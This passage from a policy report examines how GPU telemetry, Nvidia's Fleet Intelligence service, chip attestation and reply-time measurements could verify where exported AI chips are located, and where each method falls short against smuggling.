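A recipient can't tell whether the readings are genuine by looking at them. NVML returns power as a plain integer, without a signature from the chip. An encrypted connection prevents outsiders from changing the data on the way, but it doesn't help if the sender changed it first. DCGM also lets engineers insert synthetic values to test whether their alarms work, so a sample in its store may not have come from a sensor. NVIDIA describes this feature as a tool for isolated test environments.

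Inventing convincing telemetry from nothing would take some care because power, temperature and clock speed depend on each other. A GPU that drew 700 watts for a week at a constant 30 °C, for example, would look strange. But an owner with some real GPUs can reuse real readings from them, and the recipient has no reliable way to tell which GPU or which day they came from.

Ordinary telemetry therefore gives little support to any of the four claims in a location check. The serial number reaches the recipient through the owner's software, so it is weak evidence of identity. Timestamps on NVML samples come from the host's clock, which the owner can set, so they do little to establish freshness. The device queries and DCGM fields don't include geographic location, and without a signature the recipient can't confirm the data's integrity.

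On Nvidia's newer GPUs, the NVML call `nvmlDeviceGetConfComputeGpuAttestationReport` returns a report that the GPU signs with its own key. According to Nvidia, the report contains measurements that a verification service compares with expected values for the GPU's firmware and configuration. Nvidia doesn't describe signing routine power and temperature readings. Signing would make those readings much harder to forge, but a signed temperature of 61 °C still wouldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or Shenzhen.

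### CSET's verdict on inventory tools

CSET reached a similar conclusion about "inventory management tools", a wider class of software that failed its security criterion. The list of methods in Tavenner's interview doesn't name any products in this class, so placing NVML and DCGM there is an inference.

The inference seems safe for the ordinary readings. NVML and DCGM do very well on repeatability, since they can take a reading every second for years, but they do badly on CSET's other criteria. Only the operator can confirm the result, the tools fail on accuracy because they give no location estimate, and the operator controls the software. An inventory tool that also collected signed replies from each GPU might do better, because the operator could not make up the list of chips so easily.

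CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria. Under that policy, an exporter couldn't comply by sending DCGM data alone. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act is more flexible because it would accept periodic statements from companies that show secure control of their chips. Telemetry could help support those statements, especially if auditors could inspect the servers that produced it.

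### AMD's tools

The AMD SMI library does roughly the same job as NVML, and AMD's Device Metrics Exporter publishes readings for monitoring systems, as DCGM Exporter does. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes temperatures, a count of the GPUs on the machine and a health flag that the software computes for each GPU. The list marks which metrics are available when the exporter runs directly on a server and which when it runs on a host that divides its GPUs among virtual machines.

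AMD uses its own names for these metrics and sometimes retires metrics, as it has with several voltage readings. An agency that wanted one register for both companies' chips would have to translate their data into a common format. It would face the same trust problem with AMD's ordinary readings, because they also pass through a host that the owner controls.

### What telemetry is still good for

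Telemetry is more convincing as evidence against an operator than in its favour. A normal reading from a company suspected of smuggling proves very little, since a smuggler would want to send one. But the company would have no obvious reason to invent data showing that 200 GPUs stopped working on the same night. Telemetry is therefore mainly useful for keeping honest operators' records accurate and for finding discrepancies worth asking about.

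**Inventory.** DCGM can read the board serial number and UUID of every GPU it can reach, so a site can update the register each day without sending anyone to read labels. Daily updates catch typing errors and replacements that nobody recorded. They also save investigators work, because routine changes that an honest operator records promptly don't need to be followed up as anomalies. If 500 servers have the same driver and firmware versions and eight have different ones, the eight may have recently arrived from another site or may simply have missed an update.

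**Sudden changes.** GPU failures are usually scattered. At the rate of downtime that Cui and colleagues found on Delta, a site with 1,000 servers would have six or seven down at any given moment. If 40 neighbouring servers stop reporting together, a power cut or network fault is a more likely explanation than independent breakdowns. The energy counters can help distinguish the two. They measure energy used since the driver last loaded, so they restart from zero after a power cut but keep rising during a network fault. Moving the servers to another building would also reset the counters, so an investigator would check how long the gap lasted and whether the servers came back in the same chassis positions.

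**Consistency with declared use.** Since version 595, NVML has been able to report the total number of seconds a GPU has had its driver loaded. Suppose an operator declares that a GPU served customers without a break throughout November, which has 2,592,000 seconds. If the total rose by only 400,000, the driver was loaded for less than five days. A rise of 3 million would exceed the number of seconds in the month, so the data would have to be wrong. A GPU that has spent a year in a warehouse should have a total close to zero, apart from any time spent in testing.

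A low total may mean only that the GPU was idle, not that it was somewhere else. Unless the administrator turns on a setting called persistence mode, the driver can unload whenever no program is using the GPU. An owner who can alter other readings can also alter this one, so the best checks compare telemetry with records that somebody else keeps.

Electricity bills are a good example. Suppose a site reports 10,000 H100s with an average power of 600 watts each over a 30-day month:

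10,000 × 600 W = 6 MW

6 MW × 720 hours = 4,320 MWh

The site's electricity use should be higher than that, because the bill also covers processors, networking and cooling. If the utility company's meter recorded only 1,000 MWh, and the site has no generators of its own, most of the reported work can't have happened there. A reading of 5,000 MWh would fit the report but wouldn't confirm it, since other hardware in the building could have used the power.

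## Reporting a fleet to the vendor: Nvidia Fleet Intelligence

NVML and DCGM readings normally stay inside the data centre, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator installs a reporting program, called an agent, on each server and can then see every enrolled GPU on one dashboard. The service is free for companies that own, operate or rent Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It began as a tool for finding faults, and Nvidia now also wants to use it against smuggling.

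### Enrolling a server

According to NVIDIA's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, a company must have an account on NGC, Nvidia's cloud platform, and fill in a survey and an application before it can use the service. An administrator then installs the agent on each server, either as a Linux package or through Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers.

The command `fleetint precheck` tests whether a server is ready to be enrolled. According to Nvidia, it checks for a GPU from the Ampere generation (which includes the A100) or newer, a recent enough driver, a working DCGM host engine and Nvidia's attestation software. If the server fails, the administrator can enrol it only by adding the option `--force`.

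The company next creates an enrolment token, a secret string that belongs to its account. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the token page displays it only once. The agent sends the token to Nvidia over an encrypted connection and receives a second credential for its later reports. The server usually appears on the dashboard within five minutes.

The token shows which customer a server's reports belong to, but it doesn't identify the GPUs or their location. An administrator can reuse a token until it expires, and Nvidia doesn't describe any restriction on where the servers are.

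### What Nvidia receives

The agent works on three schedules. NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives these defaults:

| Data | Default interval | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Health data: readings, events and check results | 1 minute | Any interval from 1 second to 24 hours; can leave out particular kinds of data |
| Inventory of the server's hardware and software | 1 hour | Any interval of at least 5 minutes, or off |
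| Attestation | 24 hours | Any interval of at least 5 minutes, or off |

With these settings, a server sends 1,440 health reports, 24 inventories and one attestation a day. The health reports contain GPU readings such as power, temperature and utilisation, along with error codes and data about the server's processor, disks and network. The service also lists each server's hostname, its public and private IP addresses, and its driver and firmware versions, according to NVIDIA's *Get nodes overview and states*.

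The attestation is the only part that the GPU signs. Nvidia's attestation service checks it and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* notes that in Fleet Intelligence this works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. An H100 can enrol and send telemetry every minute, but the service doesn't check its identity cryptographically.

Some servers can also report "out of band", through a small management computer separate from the main operating system. An auditor could compare the management computer's hardware list with the agent's. If the lists disagreed, somebody might have altered one of them or replaced a part between readings. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the operator administers both computers.

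Nvidia's record can have gaps even without interference. The agent retries a failed report up to three times, and by default each report contains only the last minute of readings, so the first report after an hour offline would seem to omit most of that hour. The server keeps its own copy for 24 hours by default, so an investigator who wants the missing readings should ask for them the same day.

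Software faults can also make an honest operator's inventory look suspicious. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* mention two that Nvidia has since fixed. In one, the service showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which an auditor could have mistaken for copied entries. In the other, one GPU that NVML couldn't detect stopped the agent from sending its first inventory of the whole server, so one broken GPU could have made all eight in a server appear to be missing.

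Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Settings*, so an investigator could look much further back than DCGM's own short history allows. But the customer can change that period, so a government that relied on the service for audits would need to set a minimum. Otherwise, a company under investigation could choose how long the evidence was kept.

### Signed inventories

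An operator can download an inventory digitally signed by Nvidia and pass it to an auditor, who can verify the signature with a public key. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* explains that each server's entry includes the time it first enrolled and, if it was removed from the service, the time of removal. Enrolling the server again doesn't reset the first date. These dates would help an auditor compare the inventory with a chip register, which should show a repair, sale or retirement at about the time a server left the service.

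A signed inventory is better evidence than the spreadsheet of serial numbers described earlier, because the operator can't edit it after downloading it without invalidating the signature. But if software on the operator's server reported a false serial number, Nvidia would sign a file containing that false number. For GPUs that support attestation, the auditor can also look at the attestation result.

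An operator can also share live data with another organisation that has an NGC account. NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes this as a way for customers to get help from their cloud provider. The same feature might give an auditor direct access to the data, without file transfers.

### What the operator can inspect or stop

Operators can run the agent in offline mode to see what it collects. For a period the administrator chooses, such as five minutes, the agent writes its data to plain-text CSV or JSON files on the server instead of sending the data to Nvidia. Offline mode also suits sites without an internet connection, but an auditor who received such a file would have no signature from Nvidia to check.

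The operator can turn off attestation and keep the health reports, or turn off only the inventories. Unenrolling a server stops all its reports until somebody enrols it again.

An optional setting also removes servers from the dashboard automatically after they have been offline for a certain time. Nvidia keeps a list of these removals, and the servers still appear in inventory reports. This matters for enforcement because investigators would most want to ask about servers that have been offline for months.

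All this control is normal for monitoring software that a customer chooses to install. It is less suitable for a compulsory check, unless the rules also specify which functions must stay on and how often they must run.

### The compute zone and the location estimate

Fleet Intelligence may involve two kinds of location data, which press reports tend to treat as one. One is the "compute zone", a label that the operator supplies. The other is an estimate reportedly based on how long messages take to travel between the server and Nvidia.

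Compute zones started as a way to organise the dashboard. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes them as groups of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, state or country, which the operator sorts by hand. Since version 1.4.1, the administrator types the zone's name when enrolling a server, and the agent passes it on. The release notes call these zones "agent-managed" and describe the assignment as automatic, but the agent doesn't work out where the server is. If the administrator leaves out the name, the server is listed as "Unassigned".

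The operator can also give a zone a city, country, latitude and longitude. The example in Nvidia's *CLI guide* sets the city to Baltimore but gives coordinates about 27 km south of the city centre. Nvidia describes no check that the city and coordinates agree, or that the servers are there. A zone label is still useful because it gives an investigator a specific claim to test, and an operator who typed "Singapore" for servers in Shenzhen would have put a false statement on record.

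In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that the service could detect the physical location of GPUs and that its dashboard groups them by compute zone. Grouping GPUs by compute zone doesn't detect where they are, so the claim makes sense only if the service also measures something.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates where equipment is by combining the agent's data with "communications latency and other technical measurements". If so, this would be a delay-based location check, also called ping-based verification. The article doesn't explain the method or give a source for it. In its announcement, NVIDIA says only that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products".

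NVIDIA's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) lists the packages in version 1.2.1 of the open-source agent, which deal with attestation, enrolment, data export, machine information and similar tasks. No package name refers to location or timing, although one of the packages could still contain a function that measures the delay.

The attestation record is another candidate, because a signed reply to a fresh nonce would be a good message to time. NVIDIA's *attestation* (2026) lists four main fields in the record: the response from the attestation software, the time the nonce was refreshed, whether the attempt succeeded, and any error message. The refresh time is a single timestamp, but calculating a round-trip time would take two, one for sending and one for receiving.

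The agent might not need to record anything, though, because Nvidia's servers could record when they issued a nonce and when the signed reply arrived. The measured time would include the time that the GPU and its host spent preparing the reply, and each extra millisecond could increase the estimated distance by up to 100 km. Nvidia doesn't describe the service as using nonces in this way.

The data the service returns to customers is also inconclusive. According to Nvidia's August 2026 documentation, each server's entry includes a public internet address, a compute zone and an attestation result, but no delay or estimated location. Version 1.5 introduced "ingestion latency metrics" for the path from the agent to Nvidia, but the release notes present them as a way to monitor performance and find faults.

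According to the notes for version 1.9, Nvidia renamed the field `geoLocation` to `location` and a separate field, `computeZoneGeoLocation`, to `computeZoneLocation`. Having two fields suggests that the service may hold a location for a server as well as one for its zone. The server's location could come from message delays, its internet address or what the operator typed, but Nvidia doesn't specify which in the notes.

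Nvidia's public documentation therefore doesn't show where the delay is measured, or whether the timed message carries the GPU's signature. Without a signature, the message could come from any computer. Suppose a Blackwell GPU passes its daily attestation, and an unsigned message from its host later returns quickly enough to show that the sender is near Singapore. The timing would locate whichever computer replied, but the attestation wouldn't show that this computer contains the GPU. Only a check that timed the signed reply itself could connect the two results.

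### From optional tool to requirement

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It became generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. NVIDIA promoted it then as a way to spot overheating, failing parts and inconsistent software. Its three main functions were inventory, health monitoring and attestation, but the launch post didn't mention smuggling or export controls.

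Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November 2026 that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider could still refuse, but it would give up that status.

Nvidia announced a broader requirement on 30 November, in a press release titled "NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs". The company "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI. Nvidia says the aim is to let customers verify their products' identity and location for BIS audits. It will also continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

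EconoTimes reported that the requirement was already in force, but Nvidia described it in the future tense. The paragraph announcing it gives no start date, no penalty for refusing and no minimum settings for the agent. It also doesn't define "neocloud". A front company that claimed to be buying servers for its own use might fall outside the requirement.

The timing reflects political pressure. Earlier in November, BIS had issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also due to testify before Congress that week about China's access to the company's GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

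Martin also spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US rules would slow sales to customers who had already passed background checks and could end up "vilifying an entire region". But the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help customers get approval. Many providers would probably do the same, since installing a free agent is a much smaller burden than losing access to Nvidia's GPUs.

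The widely repeated enrolment figure also comes from the press release, in which Nvidia says that more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs are enrolled and that it expects the number to keep rising. At eight GPUs per server, that would be about 12,500 servers. Nvidia doesn't say how many of these GPUs are outside the United States, how many are new enough for attestation or how many have reported recently. The figure therefore measures customer adoption of the service, and the number of chips whose location anyone has verified could be much smaller.

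Most of those GPUs were presumably enrolled while the service was optional, and a smuggler would have had little reason to volunteer. Requiring enrolment makes a GPU's absence more informative, but only if Nvidia knows which GPUs should be enrolled. A provider that owned 1,000 GPUs could enrol 900 and see no warnings on its dashboard. To notice the other 100, somebody would have to compare the enrolled serial numbers with a register of what the provider had bought, including purchases from resellers.

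### Backdoors, kill switches and open-source code

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence during a dispute about whether exported chips contain hidden controls, such as backdoors (secret ways into a system) or kill switches (means of disabling a chip remotely). On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

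Nvidia replied publicly within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It was also answering people in the United States who had suggested kill switches to limit misuse. Nvidia argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch and that adding one would introduce other vulnerabilities. Four months later, when it announced Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia repeated the denial and added that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology". It also promised that the agent would be open source and that the software would only read data, not change how the GPUs were set up or ran.

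Publishing the code is a good way to support the read-only promise, because anyone can search it for commands that change a GPU's settings. An operator who doesn't trust Nvidia's ready-made package can build the agent from the published source. Operators have to repeat the check for new versions. Enrolling and running the agent requires administrator rights, so a later version that did more than read might face few technical obstacles.

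The code also helps show what data leaves the server, especially together with the offline files. It can't show what happens to the data afterwards, because that depends on Nvidia's cloud service. For example, Nvidia plans to gather anonymous fault data from its customers to help predict failures. It also hasn't explained whether BIS would get audit data from the customer or from Nvidia, which a provider in Malaysia might reasonably want to know before enrolling.

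The agent's open-source code does much less to answer the Chinese regulator's question, which was about the chip. The agent runs on the host, above the driver and the GPU's firmware, and a backdoor in either wouldn't appear in the agent's code. Even the DCGM package that the agent requires is labeled proprietary (`datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary`). Nvidia may well be right that its chips contain no backdoors, but outsiders would have to examine the firmware and hardware to confirm it.

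Stopping the agent doesn't stop the GPU, so the agent itself is not a kill switch. Nvidia can make an operator keep it running only by threatening to withhold partner status, future sales or support. This should reassure a customer who fears remote control, but it also lets a smuggler who no longer needs anything from Nvidia remove the agent.

The fear of new vulnerabilities is better founded. An agent that runs with administrator rights on thousands of valuable servers and connects to the outside world is an attractive target. Nvidia has taken some sensible precautions. The agent accepts only encrypted connections when it enrols, and by default other computers can't connect to it over the network. The release notes also list security fixes, including one in version 1.2 that blocked access to the agent from outside its container in Kubernetes installations. Nvidia has published the code,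 so independent researchers can look for such flaws, but so can attackers. The risk seems similar to that of other monitoring software, which many data centres already accept.

The data that Nvidia collects may be more valuable to a hacker than the agent. The service checks each server against Nvidia's database of known security flaws and also stores internet addresses and software versions. A hacker who broke into the service could learn which companies had large numbers of GPUs and which of their servers still had unfixed security flaws. Openness about the agent can't rule that out, because the data would be in Nvidia's cloud.

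## Proving that a reply came from a particular chip

In an attestation, the GPU signs a statement about which chip it is and what firmware it runs. The operator can withhold or delay the statement but can't alter it undetected, as they could with ordinary telemetry.

### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature needs a pair of matching keys, which are very long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anybody can use the public key to check them:

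signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

The result is "true" only if somebody with the private key signed exactly that message. Changing one character of the message makes the result "false". In practice, nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

A valid signature doesn't show whose key made it, so the checker also needs a certificate, a signed document that states who owns a public key. Certificates can form a chain, in which the owner of each key signs the certificate below. The top certificate is called the root, and the checker has to trust it from the start.

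Nvidia owns the root of trust for its GPUs. According to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, it fuses a private key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and never exposes the key to the host, the firmware or other software.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose an auditor in Washington wants to check a B200, a Blackwell GPU, in a Malaysian data centre. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed how attestation works on the older H100 from patents, driver code and their own experiments. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process on Blackwell as identical. It has six main steps:

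1. The auditor sends a nonce, a fresh random number. Nvidia's nonces are 32 bytes long, which allows 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) values, so nobody could have prepared the right reply in advance.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the original changes at all. The GPU puts 64 measurement records and the nonce into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
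3. The auditor's software checks a chain of five certificates. The GPU's permanent device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and Nvidia signs the certificate for the device identity key. Two more certificates lead to Nvidia's root. The operator's driver supplies a copy of the root certificate, but the software uses its own copy in case the driver's is fake.
4. The software asks Nvidia's online status service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates.
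5. The software checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one the auditor sent.
6. The software reads the firmware versions from the report and downloads Nvidia's reference values for them. If any measurement differs from the permitted values, the GPU fails.

The reference values come in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), which Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and driver. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its RIM Service lists what they cover, including the GPU's hardware configuration, its firmware and the microcode that the driver loads onto it. The list doesn't include monitoring software on the host, so an operator could run an altered version of DCGM and the GPU would still pass.

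Nvidia's Attestation SDK, a free software kit, collects the evidence and can either check it locally or send it to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed result. The kit's command-line tool checks evidence locally by default, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the tool. That suits a customer checking a rented GPU, but an auditor shouldn't accept a "pass" printed by a computer that the operator controls. The auditor could instead ask for the raw evidence, which the tool can check from a file, or require a result signed by NRAS.

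The auditor should also choose the nonce. The tool lets its user supply one, so an operator who chose it could send a reply that the GPU had signed months earlier. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia probably supplies the nonce, because the company gives the agent the address of a nonce service when the server enrols.

### What a pass proves

Intel (2026) runs a service that passes GPU evidence to NRAS, and it has published a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs. These are some of the fields for the first one:

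| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | The chip model |
| `ueid` | 8372…1204 | A 48-digit identity for this GPU |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | The signature is valid |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | true | The reply contains the right nonce |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the reference values |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The firmware version |
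| `dbgstat` | disabled | The GPU's debugging functions are off |

If the keys are safe, this result proves that a genuine Nvidia chip with that identity signed the reply, that its firmware matched values Nvidia had approved, and that it replied after the auditor sent the nonce. The signature also protects the report against undetected changes, but it doesn't protect any temperature or power readings that arrive with the report.

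Passing Nvidia's attestation doesn't show where the chip is. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields for each GPU in the current version of the result, and none gives a location, an owner or a workload. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also notes that the attestation doesn't address the machine's physical location.

The computer that the auditor contacts could forward the nonce to a GPU in another country and send back that GPU's signed answer, which would still be valid. Forwarding takes extra time, so the auditor would have to time the reply to notice.

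NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS states that the company collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity, which gives it one clue about location. But the GPU doesn't sign the IP address, and the operator can route the connection through another country. NVIDIA says it collects this data to provide and protect the service and to fix faults, and doesn't mention export checks.

Passing the check also does not show who owns the chip or what they use it for. The device identity key stays the same when somebody sells the GPU. A GPU training a model for a banned customer will pass just as easily as an idle one with the same firmware and settings.

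A pass covers only the GPUs that the operator submitted, just as the Fleet Intelligence dashboard covers only the servers that the operator enrolled. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs at a time and gives one overall result for the group, but that result doesn't show whether the operator has other GPUs.

A failed check is harder to interpret than a pass, because the firmware may have changed or Nvidia's service may have been slow. Intel warns that a nonce can expire during a long delay and advises customers to build in automatic retries. An auditor should repeat a failed check before treating it as a sign of tampering.

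### Linking the certified identity to the register

To use a passed test for export enforcement, the auditor must know which entry in the chip register it belongs to. The board serial number could identify the entry, but the operator can alter that number before it reaches the auditor.

Suppose the register lists 1,000 B200s at a site where only 600 remain. The operator's inventory contains all 1,000 serial numbers and shows a pass for each. If the auditor records the passes by serial number and ignores the certified identities, the 600 remaining GPUs could also have supplied the passes for the missing 400. Counting the different certified identities would expose this, because there would be only 600.

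Serial numbers can also lead to errors at an honest site. The duplicate-number bug in Fleet Intelligence, for example, could have credited two GPUs' passes to one entry and made the other entry look like a missing chip.

The auditor should therefore match passes to register entries by the device identity certificate or the `ueid`, rather than by the certificate for the attestation key. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and its firmware measurements, so a firmware update can change the key. An auditor who relied on that certificate could mistake an updated GPU for a new one.

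The UUID that NVML reads isn't a reliable link either. NVIDIA included a GPU's UUID in the first version of the attestation result, but the current version lists only the `ueid`. A register that holds only serial numbers and UUIDs therefore couldn't be matched to a current result.

As with the register's other identifiers, Nvidia is best placed to link each GPU's certified identity to its board. If it kept a record of which chip went onto which board, it could add the identities of GPUs it has already sold. Otherwise, an inspector would have to visit, read the label on a board and run an attestation on that same board using the inspector's own nonce. Replacement modules need the same care, because an operator who could enter the new link without anyone else's involvement could attach any working GPU's identity to a missing GPU's record.

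### Confidential-computing mode and ordinary mode

Nvidia developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that owns the server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection works. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine. The server's processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. The system also encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU and, on Blackwell, between GPUs. Before sending anything secret, such as the key to an AI model, the customer uses attestation to check both the processor and the GPU.

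In ordinary mode the GPU lacks these protections, and whoever runs the host can read the data passing through it. Most data centres can accept that if they trust their own staff.

A location check doesn't require the GPU's computations to be secret. The signing key is inside the chip, so an owner who can read everything the GPU is computing still can't forge its signature. The check could therefore work equally well in ordinary mode, if the GPU and its software can produce a signed report there.

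CC mode makes some kinds of monitoring harder. It disables the GPU's performance counters because a spy could use them to infer what the GPU is doing (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). DCGM's more detailed utilisation readings probably depend on those counters. An auditor who insisted on CC mode might gain a signed identity but lose some evidence of how the GPU was being used.

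CC mode also needs a processor with matching security features, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and it slows the GPU slightly. Nvidia tested it with one language model on a server with B300 GPUs. Throughput fell by 1% to 7.5% across 14 configurations, and by just under 4% on average. The tests measured a model answering requests, so they don't show how much CC mode slows training.

### Why Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest Hopper GPUs

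Hopper GPUs such as the H100 have device keys, certificates and a working attestation process. Even the China-market H20 supports CC mode, according to NVIDIA. Yet Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper GPUs only for monitoring.

The likely reason is that Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs outside CC mode, while NVIDIA built Hopper's attestation for CC mode. NVIDIA says the service's attestation "applies to non-CC mode systems". The agent collects the evidence through a library called Corelib, which communicates directly with the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib describes it as a way to attest GPUs without CC mode and lists only Blackwell as a supported generation.

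The ability to attest a chip without a confidential virtual machine is recent. NVIDIA says version 1.0.0 of the Attestation SDK, released in January 2026, still required one. Corelib needs version 1.1.0 or later, which followed in February.

| Generation | Example | Support for signed attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Proof of concept only |
| Hopper | H100 | In CC mode, but not in Fleet Intelligence |
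| Blackwell | B200 | In CC mode and in Fleet Intelligence |
| Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin systems | In Fleet Intelligence |

The Ampere entry comes from a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. The reply describes Ampere's version as a step towards Hopper's. NVIDIA confirms that attestation works in the service for Vera Rubin, the newest of the four generations.

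Nvidia hasn't explained why Corelib leaves out Hopper. The firmware may be able to produce signed reports only in CC mode, or Nvidia may not have adapted the software. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that Blackwell had more attestation features and that the company was examining options for older chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. If an update can add Hopper support, Nvidia could cover H100s already abroad, but if the limit is in the hardware, CC mode may be the only way to attest them.

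Regulators could require owners of Hopper GPUs to use confidential computing (CC) mode. But the switch takes effect only after a GPU reset, and many owners would have to move their work into confidential virtual machines. A more practical option might be to take a server out of service occasionally, start it in CC mode for a check and then return it to work. That would interrupt the customer's jobs, so it would suit a yearly audit better than a daily check.

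This gap matters because H100s appear often in the evidence on smuggling, including the marketplace listings that CNAS found. For now, Fleet Intelligence can provide its strongest evidence only for the newest chips, which leaves out several years of earlier sales.

### Trusting Nvidia's keys

Every step of attestation depends on Nvidia. The company certifies the chips, writes and signs their firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. An auditor can check the evidence without NRAS, but Intel notes that even its local verifier needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation data.

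Anyone can query Nvidia's reference values, and a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows how. A matching value shows that a GPU has the firmware Nvidia released, but that firmware may still have flaws. Gu and colleagues found much of the system hard to examine because it is proprietary. Nvidia's patents and presentations are inconsistent about which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report.

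Somebody who stole one GPU's device key could imitate only that GPU, and Nvidia could revoke its certificate after discovering the theft. Revocation matters because these certificates practically never expire. The expiry date in Intel's sample is the last day of the year 9999. Somebody who stole one of Nvidia's own certifying keys could create identities for GPUs that didn't exist. A register would limit the damage, because the invented identities wouldn't match any chip that Nvidia had sold.

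*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes recognising each GPU by small differences in how quickly its memory responds, without using Nvidia's keys. This would help someone who rents a consumer GPU that lacks attestation. It seems less suitable for export checks, because the timings would pass through the owner's software without a signature from the chip.

### Old firmware and physical attacks

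Firmware rollback means replacing current firmware with an older version, usually because the older one has a known flaw. A GPU's start-up checks confirm that Nvidia signed the firmware, and Nvidia signed the old version too.

Attestation doesn't automatically reject old firmware. The verifier looks up the reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so old firmware can still match. To reject it, Nvidia has to revoke the certificate for those values, or the auditor has to set a minimum version, which is easy to check because the attestation result includes the version numbers. It is also hard to pass off old firmware as new, because the GPU derives its attestation key partly from the firmware measurements.

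According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Hopper systems that use these security features with firmware 1.8.0 or later don't support rollback to version 1.7.1 or earlier. Nvidia doesn't specify there whether the GPU blocks the older firmware or the company just won't support it.

Physical attacks are harder to rule out. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the attestation of some server processors. Chip makers have generally replied that the technology is not meant to stop such attacks, and Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise treat "sophisticated physical attacks" on Nvidia's GPUs as out of scope.

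That is a reasonable limit for confidential computing in a large commercial cloud, where guards and cameras protect the servers and the provider has a reputation to lose. A smuggler owns the building and can spend months on a GPU without anyone watching. But each GPU has its own key, and the smuggler may have to extract the keys one at a time. Attestation is therefore probably better at preventing the diversion of thousands of GPUs than at stopping a well-funded laboratory from hiding a few.

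## Estimating a chip's location from its reply times

A signed reply shows which chip answered but not where the chip is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, can time the reply to narrow down the chip's location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly enough must be near the server.

### The distance limit

The landmark sends the chip a fresh nonce, starts its clock and stops it when the signed reply arrives. This gives the round-trip time, T. Some of that time passes while the chip and its host prepare the reply. Let t be a processing time that no genuine chip can beat. The signal can spend at most T − t travelling, and it has to cover the distance d twice at a speed no greater than v:

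T ≥ t + 2d/v

Solving for d gives the distance limit:

d ≤ v(T − t)/2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km/s, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of at most about 100 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the same limit but multiplies the one-way time by 200 km per millisecond. Confusing the two times would double or halve the calculated distance.

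The landmark needs only its own clock, so changing the host's clock doesn't help the owner. The signal may take different routes out and back, but the limit still holds because each leg covers at least the distance d.

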